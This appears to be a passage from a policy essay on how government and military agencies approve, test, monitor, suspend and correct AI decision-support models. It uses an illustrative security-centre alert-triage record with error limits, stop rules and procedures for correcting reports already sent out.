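The two sides partly disagree about different things. A model's rate of wrongly flagging harmless cases has to be measured, and neither a minister nor a supplier can settle it by assertion. Officials who answer to the public should decide whether a rate such as 1% is acceptable, because that is a judgement about harm. To keep these questions separate, an agency can have the responsible official set the limits and have testers who report to neither that official nor the supplier measure the rates. It can also require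 the supplier to disclose the failures it knows about, though the supplier can still decline to sell.

Neither side published the error rate at which it would consider a model fit for a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic's objection also has little bearing on sorting alerts or reading reports. The company did not oppose intelligence analysis, for which agencies were already using its models.

### Scope, data and people

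The rules don't specify what an official should approve, so a better starting point is a framework for military decision support from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It covers the system's scope, the data behind its conclusions, and what the people and the machine can do together.

Each use of a system needs its own approval. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from those that depend on human choices. Software can predict where a missile will land much more reliably than whether a commander will fire it. CSET also warns that flexible systems without clear uses confuse operators, and a general chatbot is the clearest example. When the Pentagon clears such a platform for secret information, staff are allowed to enter that information, but the clearance doesn't establish whether the platform's answers are right.

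A model also tends to fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. Data about war is scarce, and sensor locations and deliberate deception skew information about an enemy. An agency that tested a model on peacetime shipping should therefore repeat the test when a war diverts the ships.

CSET recommends training operators thoroughly, requiring those involved in lethal operations to pass an examination, and recertifying units at regular intervals. The examination should include wrong outputs for the operator to catch. In the aircraft experiment with West Point cadets, knowledge of AI did not predict who resisted wrong advice, so a written test on how models work could qualify people who would follow wrong advice.

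CSET would let commanders decide when and where to use a system and adjust its settings as their tolerance for risk changes. That flexibility is useful, but CSET also warns about hasty decisions when risk tolerance is high. A commander in a crisis may loosen a threshold when mistakes are most dangerous. The approval can prevent this by stating the range of settings the agency has tested.

### An approval record

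The following record is for a model that flags network alerts for analysts. **All its figures are illustrative.** The security centre receives 50,000 alerts a month, about 100 of them from real attacks. Its director has decided that a missed attack does nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Move flagged alerts to the front of the analysts' queue. The model may not close an alert, suspend an account or write any part of a report. |
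| Excluded cases | Staff misusing their own accounts |
| System | One named model version, with its instructions, settings and search tools |
| Test cases | 420 attacks, each from a different incident, and 10,000 confirmed harmless alerts, none used to adjust the system |
| Review | An analyst opens the log entries and copies out the lines that support the flag. A second analyst, who has not seen the model's answer, must agree before anyone suspends an account. |
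| Logging | Model version, instructions, each record retrieved and its date, the output, and the analyst's decision and reason |
| Owner | A named head of operations, with a named deputy |
| Approver | The centre's director |
| Expiry | Six months after approval |

The results belong in the same record:

| Error | Limit | Test result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses an attack from outside | 10% | 24 of 400 (6%) | 4–9% |
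| Model flags a harmless alert | 1.6% | 120 of 10,000 (1.2%) | 1.0–1.4% |
| Reviewer accepts a wrong flag | 15% | 14 of 200 (7%) | 4–11% |
| Reviewer rejects a right flag | 15% | 12 of 200 (6%) | 3–10% |
| Model misses misuse by staff | 10% | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11–47% |

The 1.6% limit comes from the cost formula, with the base rate of 0.2% and a recall of 90%. The model passes a limit only if the whole interval lies below it. For misuse by staff, the lower end of the interval is above 10%, so the record excludes those cases. If the testers had pooled all 420 attacks, they would have reported 29 misses, or 7%, and that average would have hidden the failure on staff misuse.

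At these rates the centre should expect about 690 flags a month, which would take 115 hours to review at ten minutes each. Reviewers would accept about 130 of them, of which 88 would be real attacks.

The system meets its limits on those numbers, but the official also needs to know whether it improves on the current arrangement. Suppose that in a trial, analysts working equal hours found 164 of 200 attacks with the model and 130 of 200 without it. The intervals are 76–87% and 58–71%, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Alerts that the model doesn't flag stay in the old queue, where analysts still take the most severe first.

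A log takes little effort to keep during the work and is almost impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Federal News Network reports that ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for how American intelligence analysts cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI. Such a citation identifies the service the analyst used, but the log must also show which records were in the model's input when it produced the answer.

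The system's owner should be one person rather than a committee, because someone must be reachable at any hour. But an owner whose budget depends on how many people use the system has a reason to keep it running, so someone else should approve it.

### Looking for errors after approval

Missed attacks are much harder to count in use than false alarms, which analysts see. About 49,300 of the centre's monthly alerts go unflagged, and if the model performs as it did in the test, about six of those are attacks. A random sample of 500 unflagged alerts would probably include none of the six. By the 3/n rule, a sample with no attacks would still be consistent with almost 300 missed attacks, three times as many attacks as the centre expects in a month.

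Staff should sample mainly near-threshold alerts and those that an older tool rated severe. If the model is ever permitted to close alerts, they should sample closed alerts the same way. They can also check whether the model flagged attacks that were discovered by other means. If a partner agency reports ten intrusions and the model flagged only six, the owner should investigate, because a model with a true miss rate of 6% would miss four or more out of ten only about once in 500 times. Attacks that partners notice may be unusual, though, so this check can't replace a measured miss rate.

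The centre can measure the rate by staging new attacks on its own network. Fifty a month would produce 300 in six months, enough for a reasonable estimate before the approval expires. Nobody on shift should know which attacks are staged, and the test team must be able to identify them all afterwards.

**Model updates.** The system needs a new test after every model update and after any change to its instructions, its search tools or the data it can reach. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models leaves time for proper testing if the agency already has a set of confirmed cases, because a computer can run all 10,420 in about a day. Retesting the reviewers takes longer. Testers should compare individual cases as well as totals. If the old and new versions each miss 24 attacks, but the new one misses nine that the old one caught, somebody should read those nine, because they may all be of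 one kind. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes and keep the old version available until the new one passes.

**Disagreement.** In the example, reviewers should reject about 81% of flags. If they start rejecting only 65%, there may have been more attacks that month, or the reviewers may have become less careful. If they reject 97%, the model may have got worse, or tired reviewers may be dismissing everything. Planted cases can help show which explanation is right. Breaking the figures down by reviewer and type of alert also helps, since one person who accepts everything will barely change the average.

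The CSET paper proposes that each military unit appoint a responsible AI officer to record system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. The record should include near misses, such as the Chinese ship report, where somebody caught the error before it did harm. For each near miss, staff should write down the model's claim, what the evidence showed, how far the claim got and who stopped it. How far it got matters because an analyst deleting an error is routine, but an error that reaches a boarding party has passed through several failed checks.

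The number of error reports will probably rise when an agency starts to ask for them, and managers shouldn't treat that first rise as proof that the model has got worse. They also shouldn't punish people for reporting, or people will report fewer of the errors they see. The agency could then calculate an error rate by dividing the number of errors by the number of outputs.

### When to stop

Staff should agree on stop rules before the system goes live, when nobody yet has a reputation or a deadline that depends on it. The example centre might use these:

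| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The model misses 8 or more of 50 staged attacks in a month | Suspend the model |
| The model raises more than 900 flags in a month | Investigate within two days, and suspend it if the extra flags are false |
| Reviewers accept 10 or more of 50 planted wrong flags | Send every accepted flag to a second reader |
| Someone changes the system without a new test | Restore the tested version or suspend the model |
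| A false output leads anyone to start an irreversible action | Suspend the model the same day |
| The approval expires | Stop using the model |

The first rule illustrates the trade-off in choosing a trigger. If the miss rate is still 6%, eight or more misses will occur by chance in about one month in a hundred. If the rate has risen to 20%, the rule has about an 81% chance of detecting the rise in the first month. A trigger of six misses raises that chance to 95%, but the centre would also suspend a sound model about one month in 13. An agency that can easily return to its old method should prefer the stricter trigger.

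The centre can return to the old method only if its analysts still know how to use it. They could work one shift a month without the model to stay in practice, which would also show whether their skill has declined.

Anyone on duty should be able to suspend the model without asking permission, but only the approver should be able to restart it, and only after a new test. A suspended model should be withdrawn if the fault can't be fixed, the corrected system fails its test, or the trial against the old process no longer shows a benefit.

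Emergencies may justify an exception. Bowman objects that waivers at Homeland Security need no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no end date. ODNI's intelligence directive is a little stricter, and normally requires an agency to report a waiver of a minimum risk practice within three days. A good local rule would require the approver's signature, a report within three days and an end date within the month. It should never allow the system's owner to waive a stop rule alone.

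### Reports already sent out

Switching off a model doesn't correct its earlier mistakes. Suppose the centre finds on 20 June that an update on 3 June raised the miss rate from 6% to 20%. In those 17 days the centre received about 28,000 alerts, including some 57 attacks, and the model probably missed 11 of them instead of the three expected at the old rate. Staff should run all the alerts from that period through the previous version and read any that it flags and the faulty version didn't. They must reopen any of these that people have closed in the meantime.

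The agency should first find every written report that relied on the faulty version, which takes minutes with a proper log. West Midlands Police needed more than five weeks to trace one invented football match. The agency should then start with the reports that somebody is about to act on, and telephone the people concerned before it checks anything else. After that, it can check the claims that each decision depends on against their original sources.

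The agency should send a correction to everyone who received the report, stating which claim was wrong, what the evidence shows and which conclusions change. If it announces only that it has withdrawn the report, readers may keep believing the claim. Other offices may have quoted it in their own reports, and those need corrections too.

The agency should keep the original report, clearly marked, because investigators will need to see what decision-makers read. It should also remove the false claim from any collection that a model searches. Otherwise the replacement model may retrieve the old report and repeat the error, citing a genuine document. The same risk applies to systems like Elastic's, which learn from how analysts closed earlier cases.
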